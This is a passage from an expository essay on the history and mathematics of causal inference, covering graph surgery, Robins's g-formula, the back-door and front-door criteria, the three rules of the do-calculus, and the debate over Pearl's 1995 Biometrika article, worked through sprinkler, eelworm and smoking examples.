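When we see the sprinkler on, the odds are four to one that the season is dry. Turning it on leaves the two seasons equally likely, which is why the rainy-season entries have to grow so much more. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

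| | Seen | Set |
|---|---|---|
| P(rain), sprinkler on | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| P(rain), sprinkler off | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| P(wet), sprinkler on | 0.918 | 0.9315 |
| P(wet), sprinkler off | 0.45 | 0.345 |

Setting the sprinkler has no effect on the rain, but setting it on rather than off raises the probability of a wet pavement by 0.5865. Comparing recorded days with the sprinkler on and off gives a difference of only 0.468, because the days when it is off tend to be rainier.

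We can get the same numbers without writing out the whole distribution. Adding up the truncated product over the other variables gives

P(y | do(x)) = sum over the values of X's parents of P(y | x, parents) P(parents).

This is called adjusting for the parents. With the sprinkler on, the pavement is wet with probability 0.909 in the dry season and 0.954 in the rainy season. Weighting these by the ordinary probabilities of the seasons, 0.5 each, gives 0.9315. Conditioning weights them by 0.8 and 0.2 instead, which gives 0.918.

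Seeing and setting a variable are sometimes equivalent. Pearl's sufficient condition is that the variable d-separates its parents from the outcome. If we add Slippery to the network again, with Wet as its only parent, a pavement that someone has hosed down is as likely to be slippery as one we find wet.

### Arrows, equations and an extra node

The derivation used two descriptions of an intervention: deleting the arrows into the variable, and replacing its equation with a constant, as Strotz and Wold had done in 1960. A third description keeps the whole network and adds a node. For the sprinkler, the new node F has an arrow into Sprinkler and three values: idle, do(on) and do(off). If F is idle, Sprinkler follows its original probability table, and if F is do(on), the sprinkler is on with probability 1, whatever the season.

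An intervention then becomes an ordinary observation that F has the value do(on), and the usual rules of probability apply. Two paths connect F to Rain, one through Sprinkler and Season and the other through Sprinkler and Wet. A collider at Sprinkler blocks the first path and a collider at Wet blocks the second, so observing F leaves the probability of rain at 0.35. This result doesn't depend on how likely the intervention was.

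That likelihood does matter to an observer who finds the sprinkler on and does not know why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has turned it on, and that otherwise it follows its usual pattern. The probability that it is on is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the probability that it is on and it rains is 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.125. The probability of rain given that the sprinkler is on is therefore 0.125 / 0.55, or about 0.23, which is between the 0.20 for seeing and the 0.35 for setting. Philip Dawid later based an approach to causation on nodes of this kind.

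Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls the node and the altered equations equivalent, since both lead to the truncated factorisation. The sense in which deleting arrows is equivalent to replacing equations is less obvious, because do(on) and do(off) give the same graph but different equations. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, made the comparison exact by drawing an arrow from one variable to another only if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the value the function gives the second. Deleting the arrows into the variables set by the intervention then gives the same graph as replacing their functions with constants and redrawing the arrows by this rule.

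A hand-drawn graph may contain arrows that the functions do not use. Suppose a cautious modeller adds Season → Wet, although the season makes no difference to the pavement once we know whether the sprinkler is on and whether it is raining. If someone turns on the sprinkler, surgery leaves this arrow in place, but the graph read from the functions omits it, so the two graphs differ. If someone instead sets the pavement to wet, both procedures remove the arrow and the graphs agree. Makhija proves that the graphs agree for a given intervention exactly when every unused arrow points into a variable it sets, and for all interventions exactly when there are no unused arrows. Lean, a proof checker, verified the results.

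The proof takes only a few lines. The mismatch does not lead to wrong predictions, because the functions still determine the values; the modeller with the extra arrow only misses an independence. Makhija's models contain no probabilities, so the theorem covers how an action changes a system but not the factorisation that follows from it.

### Three graphs with one distribution

Two other networks are Markov equivalent to the sprinkler network and fit the same sixteen probabilities. One of them reverses the arrow between Season and Sprinkler, which leaves Sprinkler with no parents. Surgery then has no arrows to delete, so setting Sprinkler gives the same probabilities as observing it. In this network, a passer-by who turns on the sprinkler makes the dry season more likely and lowers the probability of rain to 0.20.

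The other alternative has Rain → Season → Sprinkler. It gives the right answer for turning on the sprinkler, but not for making it rain, say by seeding the clouds:

| Graph | P(rain given do(on)) | P(on given do(rain)) |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler ← Season → Rain | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Sprinkler → Season → Rain | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Sprinkler ← Season ← Rain | 0.35 | 0.29 |

All three rows come from applying the same rule to the same distribution, and they differ only in which tables we take to be mechanisms. We can use the truncated factorisation to derive predictions from causal assumptions, but the assumptions have to come from elsewhere.

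### Who found the formula

James Robins, a physician who did not use Bayesian networks, was the first to publish the formula. He had testified in workers' compensation cases, where lawyers asked whether chemicals at work had probably caused a worker's illness. He enrolled in biostatistics classes and was dismayed to find that they excluded this question, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014). In a 1986 paper, he dealt with exposures and treatments that change over time.

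Richardson and Rotnitzky use the example of patients with HIV. Doctors decide whether to give a drug (A1), later measure the patient's count of CD4 immune cells (L), decide whether to give the drug again (A2), and record whether the patient survives (Y). The CD4 count is both an effect of the first treatment and a reason for the second. Robins showed that in such cases the standard analysis of survival over time could give misleading results, whether or not it adjusted for measurements like L.

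The g-formula, as Robins called it, gives the distribution that would result if everyone received treatments a1 and a2:

P(l | a1) × P(y | a1, l, a2).

The full joint distribution has two more factors, P(a1) and P(a2 | a1, l), which describe how doctors choose the treatments. The g-formula leaves them out, so it is the truncated factorisation for two interventions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the patients who get the first treatment have a high count. Doctors give the second treatment to 30% of these patients and to 90% of those with a low count. With both treatments, 90% of patients with a high count survive, and 60% of those with a low count. If everyone received both treatments, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78% would survive. Among the patients who actually received both, only 70% survive, because the doctors mostly gave the second treatment to the sicker ones. The g-formula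 corrects for this if the doctors' choices depended on nothing relevant except the recorded treatment and count.

Robins drew trees with a branch for every possible history, rather than DAGs. Richardson and Rotnitzky, who have worked closely with Robins, call his 1986 paper "a difficult read". They say that this work first appeared in a major statistical journal in 1992, after many rejections.

The versions for DAGs appeared in quick succession. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines report that the statistician Stephen Fienberg independently conjectured the formula in a seminar in 1991. In *Rank-based Systems*, Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992) presented a version that uses ranks instead of probabilities. A rank is a whole number that measures how surprising an event would be, with 0 for an ordinary event and 1 or more for a surprising one. This version adds ranks instead of multiplying probabilities,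 so an intervention removes a term from a sum.

In 1993, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines published their manipulation theorem, which covers interventions that alter several tables at once, including those whose new tables do not fix a variable at one value. For example, a faulty timer might turn on the sprinkler half the time in each season. The sprinkler runs as often as before, but the probability of a wet pavement falls from 0.684 to 0.5 × 0.9315 + 0.5 × 0.345 = 0.638, because the sprinkler now runs more often in the rain and less often when the pavement would otherwise be dry. Pearl published the version with an extra node the same year. Druzdzel and Simon, also in 1993, stated when a network describes separate mechanisms, but they gave no formula.

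Robins therefore had the formula at least five years before anyone derived it for a DAG. Pearl does not dispute this. The 1995 article says that one can obtain the formula from page 1423 of Robins's paper, and the 1994 paper lists the book by Spirtes and colleagues ahead of Pearl's own article. Richardson and Rotnitzky credit that book with introducing causal DAGs. This overlooks the 1992 paper, at least if *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2013), a work from 1993, describes it correctly. Pearl cites the 1992 paper there for a definition of a causal network as a Bayesian network that also represents actions correctly. But the 1992 version used ranks, and the book does seem to contain the first general theorem for probabilities.

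Many people learned the formula through Bayesian networks, although it did not originate there. The networks made it easier to apply. Robins had to specify in advance which variables were treatments, whereas a user of a causal network can choose any variable and see from the graph which conditional probability table to remove.

The notation took longer to settle. Goldszmidt and Pearl wrote do(x) in 1992. Pearl used set(x) and do(x) in separate articles in 1993, do(x) in 1994 and set(x) in 1995, and finally kept do. In a 2015 blog post, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, he recalled introducing "set" in 1993 and later changing it to "do", but a footnote in the 1994 paper shows that "do" came first.

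### When an action changes more than one thing

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that real policies rarely resemble graph surgery. A government that wants people to smoke less cannot set anyone's smoking to zero, but it can ban advertising or raise taxes. These measures may change many other things, some of them unforeseen.

Pearl replies that the calculation also works for messy interventions, as long as the model includes everything they change. This is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen changes. He also argues that the effect of smoking itself is worth knowing even if no policy can isolate it. The body's response to smoke is presumably much the same everywhere, while the response to advertising varies between cultures. A researcher who knows how the body responds to smoke can use that knowledge to assess many policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, for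 example, nobody would need to study whether a tobacco tax prevents it.

Some early users of causal networks restricted the assumption from the start. In 1994, *Action Networks* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 2013) allowed only certain variables to be controlled, and only under stated preconditions. Darwiche and Goldszmidt also noticed a difficulty with repeated actions. Suppose turning the key starts a car with probability 0.9. If a driver turns the key several times and nothing happens, a network that treats each attempt separately still gives the next one a 90% chance of success. A sensible driver expects it to fail, because whatever went wrong is probably still wrong. Darwiche and Goldszmidt therefore modeled faults in a mechanism as persisting from one moment to the next.

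In his 1994 paper, Pearl acknowledges a related limit. The truncated factorisation starts from general knowledge, before any observation of the case at hand. If the passer-by first notices that the pavement is wet and then turns off the sprinkler, we have to decide which facts still hold afterwards. The season presumably stays the same, but the pavement may dry, and the probability tables do not specify how long that takes.

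### Setting someone's weight

Sometimes it is unclear what the intervention would be. In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that researchers studying obesity and mortality do not specify which interventions on body mass index they are comparing. Different ways of changing a person's index may affect mortality differently, even if they produce the same index.

Suppose that losing 10 kilograms by itself adds two years to a person's life. Losing the weight through exercise adds another year, because exercise is also good for the heart, so the total gain is three years. Losing it by taking up smoking takes away five years through lung disease and other harms, for a net loss of three years. In Hernán and Taubman's view, the question of what losing 10 kilograms does has no single answer.

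Pearl answers that there is one, and that here it would be two years. The expression do(weight) refers to a hypothetical intervention that changes weight directly and affects other things only through weight. No one can carry it out, but Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" doing so, and insists that the effect is defined even though we can't copy her. Doctors talk about the effects of blood pressure without saying how someone would change it. The number could also guide decisions. If one unit of obesity shortened life by 20 years, it would be worth searching for a weight-loss drug even if the first candidates had side effects, but the search would be a waste of money if the loss were a tenth of a year.

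This is a good defence of the quantity in the example, where lifespan depends on weight in a definite way, but it is less certain to hold for real bodies. A muscular person and one who is not can have the same body mass index. If the heart responds to fat and not to the index, an intervention on the index must specify which tissue to remove, even if Lady Nature performs it. Pearl assumes in passing that researchers can agree on a set of measurements that characterises obesity. Suitable measurements, such as the amount and location of fat, would remove much of the objection, but choosing them is most of the work that Hernán and Taubman were asking for.

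Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that Pearl's structural equations require every variable to be one that somebody could set, while Robins's more cautious approach does not. An analyst using Robins's approach can include weight in the model as a measurement, like the CD4 count, and ask only about the effects of diets and exercise programmes.

### Laws without arrows, and loops

Pearl uses the example of gas pressure to defend asking about the effect of a variable like obesity. At equilibrium, a gas satisfies PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant. Nobody can therefore change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, yet it makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

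Surgery can give the wrong answer if we ask about the volume instead. In units where nR = 1, a gas with T = 300 and V = 100 has P = 3. If we write the law as the structural equation P = T/V and then set P to 6, surgery deletes the equation and leaves volume and temperature at 100 and 300, which violates the ideal gas law. In reality, doubling the pressure by pushing in a piston at constant temperature reduces the volume to 50, while doubling it by heating a sealed, rigid can raises the temperature to 600.

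Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, concludes that such a law has no arrow until someone intervenes. Kalinin proposes storing the law without a direction and requiring anyone who intervenes to name two variables, the one they fix and the one that adjusts. Fixing pressure with volume adjusting gives V = T/P. The law then becomes an ordinary structural equation, provided that the new arrows do not create a loop. Joris Mooij and colleagues had already developed related methods. One labels each equilibrium equation with the variable it determines, to show which equation an intervention replaces. Another keeps the gas law in force under every intervention, and has no solution if someone fixes pressure, volume and temperature at values that contradict it.

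Feedback is a more familiar difficulty, because a DAG cannot contain a loop. Equations that form a loop can still have a solution. Suppose two neighbours each play music at half the other's volume plus 1. The only stable outcome is a volume of 2 for both. If someone fixes the first neighbour's volume at 4, we delete that neighbour's equation, and the second neighbour's volume becomes 3. But if each plays at twice the other's volume plus 1, the only solution is −1 for both, which is meaningless as a volume, and in practice the noise would keep rising. Kalinin says that Strotz and Wold, and later Spirtes, dealt with loops by requiring a unique stable solution. Stephan Bongers, Mooij and others have since worked out more generally when a cyclic model gives definite answers about interventions. Such models also need σ-separation, a stricter test for independence than d-separation.

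The alternative is to put time back into the model. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns on the heater, which changes the temperature. With a separate variable for each moment, the temperature at noon affects the heater a minute later, which affects the temperature a minute after that, and the loop becomes a long DAG. Kalinin prefers this approach for physical systems but doesn't claim that cyclic models are illegitimate. Pearl argued similarly, in reply to a critic named Neuberg, that an equilibrium such as supply equalling demand follows from more detailed mechanisms, all of which have a direction. Kalinin accepts this and identifies the detailed mechanisms with differential equations. However, the long DAG requires knowing how the system changes from one moment to the next, which someone who has measured it only at equilibrium may not know.

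## Hidden variables and the three rules of the do-calculus, 1993–1995

To calculate an effect by graph surgery, we need data on the parents of the variable we set, but often one of them is unmeasured. Pearl began a 1995 article in the statistics journal *Biometrika* with an example from the statistician William Cochran, in which farmers fumigate the soil to kill eelworms that damage their oats. The number of eelworms last year, which nobody counted, affects both which plots the farmers choose to fumigate and how many eelworms there are this year, and therefore the crop. Without that count, we can't adjust for last year's eelworms.

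Between 1993 and 1995, Pearl found two conditions, the back-door and front-door criteria, under which we can calculate an effect from the observed variables even when others are hidden. He also found three more general rules, the do-calculus, from which we can derive both criteria. He particularly hoped to win over statisticians. *A Causal Calculus for Statistical Research* (1995), a workshop paper, attributes their reluctance to deal with causes to the lack of a notation that distinguishes causal influence from association.

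### Two models with the same data

A causal effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine it uniquely. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines this to mean that any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and have the same observed distribution must also give the same effect. We can therefore prove that an effect is not identifiable by finding two models that have the same graph and observed distribution but give different effects.

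The simplest example has an arrow X → Y and a hidden variable U with arrows into both. Let U be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let X always equal U. Now consider two ways in which Y could get its value:

- Model A: Y copies X, with a 10% chance of error.
- Model B: Y copies U, with a 10% chance of error.

In both models, X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.45 and both 0 with probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability 0.05. But if someone sets X to 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 in model A and 0.5 in model B, because in model B X has no effect on Y and U is still a fair coin. Observations of X and Y alone cannot show which answer is right, however large the sample.

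Each model leaves one arrow unused, but this is not what causes the problem. The data contain no case in which X is 1 and U is 0. If q is the probability that Y = 1 in such a case, then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q.

In model A, q = 0.9, and in model B, q = 0.1, but q could be any number from 0 to 1, and both arrows matter for most values. The data therefore only narrow the answer to somewhere between 0.45 and 0.95.

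Pearl calls this arrangement a bow pattern because he draws the hidden common cause as a dashed arc over the arrow from X to Y. The effect of X on Y remains unidentifiable when the pattern is part of a larger graph. Adding arrows elsewhere cannot make it identifiable, since an extra arrow can only remove independences.

This differs from linear models. Sewall Wright could estimate how pork buyers responded to price because the corn crop affected supply but not demand, and he assumed linear equations. A clinical trial in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment has the same structure. Random assignment affects which treatment patients take, but hidden traits may affect both that choice and how they fare. Without linearity or another extra assumption, researchers can use the assignment only to put upper and lower bounds on the treatment's effect.

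### The back-door criterion

Even if a parent of X is hidden, we may be able to block its influence further along the path. A back-door path from X to Y is one that starts with an arrow into X. According to the criterion, which Pearl published in 1993, a set of observed variables Z is suitable for adjustment if

1. Z contains no descendants of X, and
2. Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

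The effect is then identifiable, and the adjustment formula is

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z).

The formula works because, once we know Z, the only remaining connection between X and Y is the effect of X on Y. Since X does not affect Z, setting X leaves P(z) unchanged.

In the sprinkler network, the only back-door path from Sprinkler to Wet is Sprinkler ← Season → Rain → Wet. Adjusting for the season, as we did before, gives 0.9315 for the probability of a wet pavement when someone turns on the sprinkler. But suppose nobody recorded the season. Rain also blocks the path, and the sprinkler does not affect it, so we can adjust for rain instead:

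P(wet | do(on)) = 0.99 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.9315.

For turning the sprinkler off, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.345. Both numbers match the results of surgery, although this calculation does not use the season.

Ignoring the first condition can produce wrong results. Suppose we want to know whether the sprinkler affects the rain, and we adjust for both the season and the pavement, which is a descendant of the sprinkler. The formula then gives a probability of rain of about 0.26 with the sprinkler on and 0.51 with it off, which wrongly implies that turning on the sprinkler makes rain less likely. Adjusting for the season alone gives the correct probability, 0.35 in both cases.

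Adjusting for a common cause is not always enough. In one of Pearl's diagrams, a variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, but it is also a collider on another back-door path. Adjusting for it blocks one path and opens the other, so we must adjust for a second variable.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, credit Ilya Shpitser with the exact condition under which the adjustment formula holds. In the eelworm problem, no measured variables satisfy the back-door criterion. One back-door path runs from the fumigant through last year's eelworms, the birds that eat them and the end-of-season eelworm count to the crop. The end-of-season count is the only measured variable between the fumigant and the crop on that path, but the fumigant affects it, so the criterion rules it out.

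### Three rules

The do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. Each rule has a condition that we test by deleting some arrows from the graph and checking for d-separation. In these rules, X, Y, Z and W can each be a set of variables. X has been set to x, W has been observed, and either can be empty.

Rule 1 allows us to drop an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

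if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X. Deleting these arrows gives the graph of the system after the intervention. This is still a DAG with independent disturbances, so d-separation is still a valid test of independence.

Suppose a faulty timer can turn on the sprinkler. If we find the sprinkler running, we suspect that the season is dry, but less so once we learn that the timer is faulty. If we turned on the sprinkler ourselves, the state of the timer gives us no information about the season. Sprinkler is a collider between Season and Timer, and turning it on ourselves corresponds to deleting the arrows into it, which removes the path.

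Rule 2 allows us to replace an action with an observation, or the reverse:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and out of Z. The only paths left from Z are then back-door paths. If these are all blocked, it makes no difference to Y whether someone set Z to z or Z took that value by itself. In the dry season, for example, the pavement is wet with probability 0.909 whether we find the sprinkler on or turn it on. If we do not know the season, a back-door path is open, and the probabilities are 0.918 and 0.9315.

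Rule 3 allows us to drop an action altogether:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows into every variable in Z that is not an ancestor of a variable in W. (We look for these ancestors after deleting the arrows into X.) If we have observed nothing, we simply delete all the arrows into X and Z. For example, no open path then leads from Sprinkler to Rain, so P(rain | do(on)) = P(rain) = 0.35.

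The exception for ancestors of W is the hardest part of the calculus to understand, so consider an example with the graph Season → Sprinkler → Meter. The water meter shows high use with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off. A high reading suggests that the sprinkler is on and so that the season is dry, giving P(dry | high) = 0.74. If we turn on the sprinkler ourselves, the reading is no evidence about the season, and P(dry | do(on), high) = 0.5. The two probabilities differ, so we cannot drop do(on). If we deleted the arrow into Sprinkler, nothing would connect Sprinkler to Season, and the rule would wrongly let us drop do(on). The exception prevents this error by keeping the arrow, because Sprinkler is an ancestor of the observed meter reading.

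We can explain this with the extra node F, which represents someone's decision to intervene on the sprinkler. F and Season both have arrows into Sprinkler, so Sprinkler is a collider between them. The meter reading is indirect evidence about Sprinkler, so conditioning on it opens the path, and learning whether someone decided to intervene then affects what we should believe about the season. In general, Rule 3 requires F to be d-separated from Y. Pearl credits his student David Galles with proving that deleting the arrows correctly tests for this.

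In their comment on the 1995 article, Stephen Fienberg, Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes pointed out that if a rule's condition fails, some distribution that fits the graph violates the rule's equation. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) contains a lemma to the same effect. The equation can still hold by coincidence, as when the effects along two paths cancel.

### Deriving the front-door formula

When studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, the tobacco companies and some statisticians, including Ronald Fisher, objected that a hidden gene might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. If smoking may also cause cancer directly, the graph has the bow pattern, and the effect of smoking on cancer is not identifiable. Pearl's solution was to also measure the tar in people's lungs, which lies between smoking and cancer in the graph.

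Let X be smoking, Z tar, Y cancer and U the hidden genotype. The arrows are X → Z, Z → Y, U → X and U → Y. The missing arrows mean that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and that the genotype affects tar only through smoking. In *If correlation doesn’t imply causation, then what does?*, Nielsen uses "tar" for all the deposits that smoking leaves in the lungs, and finds it highly unlikely that a gene would put them there in any other way.

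We want P(y | do(x)), and the only back-door path from X runs through U, which we cannot observe. We start by splitting the cases according to tar:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(z | do(x)) P(y | do(x), z).

The first factor needs only one step:

1. P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x), by rule 2. If we delete the arrow out of X, the only path from X to Z is X ← U → Y ← Z, and the collider at Y blocks it.

The second factor needs more work, because no rule will remove do(x) immediately. The trick is to add an action before taking one away:

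2. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), by rule 2 in reverse. If we delete the arrows into X and out of Z, no path connects Z and Y.
3. P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)), by rule 3. If we delete the arrows into X and into Z, no path connects X and Y. Once someone has fixed the amount of tar, smoking makes no further difference.

It remains to find the effect of tar on cancer. We split the cases again, this time by whether people smoke. These are the smoking habits people actually have, so we write x′ to keep them apart from the value x that someone sets:

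P(y | do(z)) = sum over x′ of P(x′ | do(z)) P(y | do(z), x′).

4. P(x′ | do(z)) = P(x′), by rule 3. If we delete the arrow into Z, the only path between Z and X has a collider at Y. Putting tar in people's lungs does not change whether they smoke.
5. P(y | do(z), x′) = P(y | z, x′), by rule 2. If we delete the arrow out of Z, the only path left is Z ← X ← U → Y, and the observed smoking habit blocks it.

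Putting everything together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(z | x) × [sum over x′ of P(y | x′, z) P(x′)].

The right-hand side contains no do and no U. The inner sum gives the effect of tar by back-door adjustment for smoking. The derivation does not need rule 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population smokes, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The risks of cancer are:

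| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Non-smokers | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The observed risk is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 for smokers and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12 for non-smokers. To find the effect of smoking, we first calculate the effect of tar. If everyone had tar, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, and if nobody had it, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. If everyone smoked, 90% would have tar, so the risk would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32.

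Textbooks on experiments had long warned against adjusting for anything that the treatment affects, and an ordinary adjustment for tar would indeed be a mistake here:

| | Observed | Ordinary adjustment for tar | Front-door formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Not smoking | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Difference | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The ordinary adjustment compares smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar. Under our assumptions, smoking has no effect on cancer except through tar, so the difference of 0.40 between them comes entirely from the genotype. The front-door formula instead multiplies the effects of two causal steps. Smoking raises the probability of tar by 0.8 and tar raises the risk of cancer by 0.2, so smoking raises the risk of cancer by 0.16.

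We can check in two cases that the details of the genotype do not matter. Suppose half the population has it, all of them smoke, and nobody else does. The risks in the table for smokers and non-smokers are then the risks for people with and without the genotype, and surgery gives a risk of 0.48 if everyone smokes. Suppose instead that only 90% of people with the genotype smoke, and that 10% of the others do. To fit the same data, people with the genotype must have a risk of 0.75 with tar and 0.55 without, and the others must have a risk of 0.25 with tar and 0.05 without. Surgery again gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.48.

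The formula applies to any graph in which Z satisfies the front-door criterion:

1. Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y.
2. There is no open back-door path from X to Z.
3. X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

Wu and Robeva show that only the first of these conditions is necessary, and that the formula remains valid in some graphs that violate the other two. To see why the first is necessary, suppose that smoking causes cancer only through a route that bypasses the lungs, and that tar is unrelated to both smoking and cancer. The front-door formula would then wrongly give the same risk whether or not people smoke.

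### Calculating with unknown tables

Surgery on the full smoking network would require the frequency of the genotype and the cancer risks of people with and without it, but the front-door calculation uses neither. The do-calculus extends surgery mainly by letting us sometimes predict the effect of an action from a graph even if some of its tables are unknown. In his 1994 paper, Pearl presented this as a practical matter for builders of AI systems. An expert may lack the patience or knowledge to fill in every table, and a variable such as "life style" may be hard to put into numbers.

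Before introducing the rules, Pearl's 1995 article derives the front-door formula by writing down the result of surgery, with U included, and using the independences in the graph to eliminate U. Pearl says that James Robins worked this way, but that he knew of no systematic method for removing the hidden variables. With the do-calculus, hidden variables never enter the expressions and appear only in the graph, where they may leave a path open.

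In the eelworm example, the rules lead to a longer formula that uses the fumigation, the crop and three eelworm counts, taken before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. It doesn't require data on the birds or last year's eelworms. The graph also helps a researcher decide which assumptions to worry about. The effect of the fumigant would no longer be identifiable if a hidden factor affected both the crop and the end-of-season eelworms, but it could still be calculated if the hidden factor affected the crop and the eelworms that remain just after treatment.

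Researchers can also use the rules to combine observations with experiments. For example, they cannot easily set a person's cholesterol to learn how it affects the heart, but they can control what people eat. Pearl shows that controlling diet can be enough if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and the effect of cholesterol is identifiable once they control diet.

Less intuitively, the effect of two actions together may be identifiable when the effect of one of them alone is not, a point that Pearl learned from Robins. The calculus also covers policies that depend on what someone observes. Suppose a gardener decides to run the sprinkler throughout the dry season and never in the rainy season. The pavement would then be wet with probability 0.5 × 0.909 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.7145. To calculate this, we need the sprinkler's effect within each season, P(wet | do(x), season), which can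 be harder to identify than its overall effect.

In the 1995 article, Pearl left open whether the three rules could derive every identifiable effect.

### How far the assumptions can be tested

*Biometrika* printed nine comments on Pearl's article, followed by his rejoinder. Many of the commentators welcomed the graphs as a way to state causal assumptions, and Robins called the rules "remarkable and path-breaking". They were less happy about where the assumptions would come from. Pearl had admitted in the article that observational studies usually cannot test them, but Philip Dawid thought Pearl had written so little about this that readers might think it unimportant.

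The statistician David Freedman agreed that Pearl had given causal assumptions an "operational meaning" if that meant stating them sharply, but thought it a considerable overstatement if it meant that researchers now had feasible ways to check them. In particular, he doubted that a person's disturbance term would stay the same under an intervention. Pearl replied that the term stays the same by definition under the hypothetical intervention do(x), and that a model has to include the side effects of any real intervention. He gave Nancy Cartwright much the same answer, and in both cases its weakness is that it doesn't help a researcher find out what the side effects are.

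Paul Rosenbaum, another statistician, gave two medical examples. In 1976, Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling gave vitamin C to patients with advanced cancer and reported that these patients lived longer than untreated ones. They had not randomised the patients, but they believed the two groups were close to random samples. A later randomised trial found no benefit. Rosenbaum wrote that both studies had the same diagram, Treatment → Survival, but only one gave the right answer.

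The other example was a randomised trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats. Among patients assigned to the drug, 15% of those who took it properly had died after five years, compared with 25% of those who did not. The placebo group showed a similar gap, with 15% and 28% respectively, so the gap was not evidence that the drug worked. Overall, the drug and placebo groups had similar death rates. Rosenbaum drew the chain Assignment → Amount taken → Survival and argued that the front-door theorem would have led to the wrong conclusion.

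Pearl answered that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong graphs. Without randomisation, a graph for vitamin C needs an arc for hidden common causes of treatment and survival, which makes the effect unidentifiable. The clofibrate graph needs a similar arc between the amount taken and survival, because people who take their pills may differ from those who don't. Pearl added that Rosenbaum's chain implies a conditional independence that the data violate.

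He was right about both graphs. But in the clofibrate trial, the placebo group provided evidence that the arc was needed. Cameron and Pauling had no such evidence and could have left out the arc in good faith. A graph would have made their assumption easier for others to see and challenge, but it took a randomised trial to refute their conclusion.

Rosenbaum wanted researchers to look for assumptions they could support, whereas the theorems in the article concern the minimum assumptions needed to identify an effect. Besides randomisation, he recommended checking whether a conclusion survives large violations of the assumptions, and gave as an example the conclusion that heavy smoking causes lung cancer. He also cited Fisher's advice to "make your theories elaborate", meaning that a causal hypothesis should have many different testable consequences.

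### Doubts about the front door

Several commentators questioned the smoking example. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth thought researchers could rarely be confident that a hidden cause of treatment and outcome had no direct effect on the variable in between. Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin suggested two ways this assumption might fail. Smokers may be more likely to live in cities, where polluted air also leaves tar in the lungs, or to spend time with other smokers and breathe in their smoke. Imbens and Rubin accused Pearl of hiding such assumptions, since he had mentioned only that any effect of smoking on cancer must go through tar. They also warned that graphs could give researchers a "false sense of confidence".

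Pearl apologised for the brief wording but denied that the graph hid anything. He argued that the missing arc between smoking and tar represented the assumption that nothing confounds them, and that modellers using a graph are reminded to ask, for every pair of variables, whether an arrow or arc is missing. He thought that repeated warnings against overconfidence had done statistics more harm than graphs ever could. He seems right that the graph makes the omission easy to notice, since Imbens and Rubin noticed it. This leaves open whether city air matters enough to invalidate the calculation. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) addresses the case where a hidden variable also affects the intermediate variable, here tar.

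Data on smoking, tar and cancer alone cannot answer the question. Suppose there is no genotype, smoking causes cancer both through tar and directly, and the risks in our table are the true probabilities for each combination. The data would be the same, but the effect of smoking would be 0.56, the full observed difference, instead of 0.16. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022) make the general point in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* that with only these three variables, the front-door graph places no restriction on the data, so no result could count against it.

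They also show that a fourth variable can make a test possible. In their example, smoking may cause heart disease through high blood pressure, and the additional variable, which they call an anchor, is whether the person had high blood pressure in the past. The anchor may affect both smoking and present blood pressure, but it must have no direct effect on heart disease. If someone then set everyone's present blood pressure, their medical history would no longer be related to heart disease. In terms of the observed data, with A for the anchor and Z for present blood pressure, the quantity

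sum over x of P(x | a) P(y | a, x, z)

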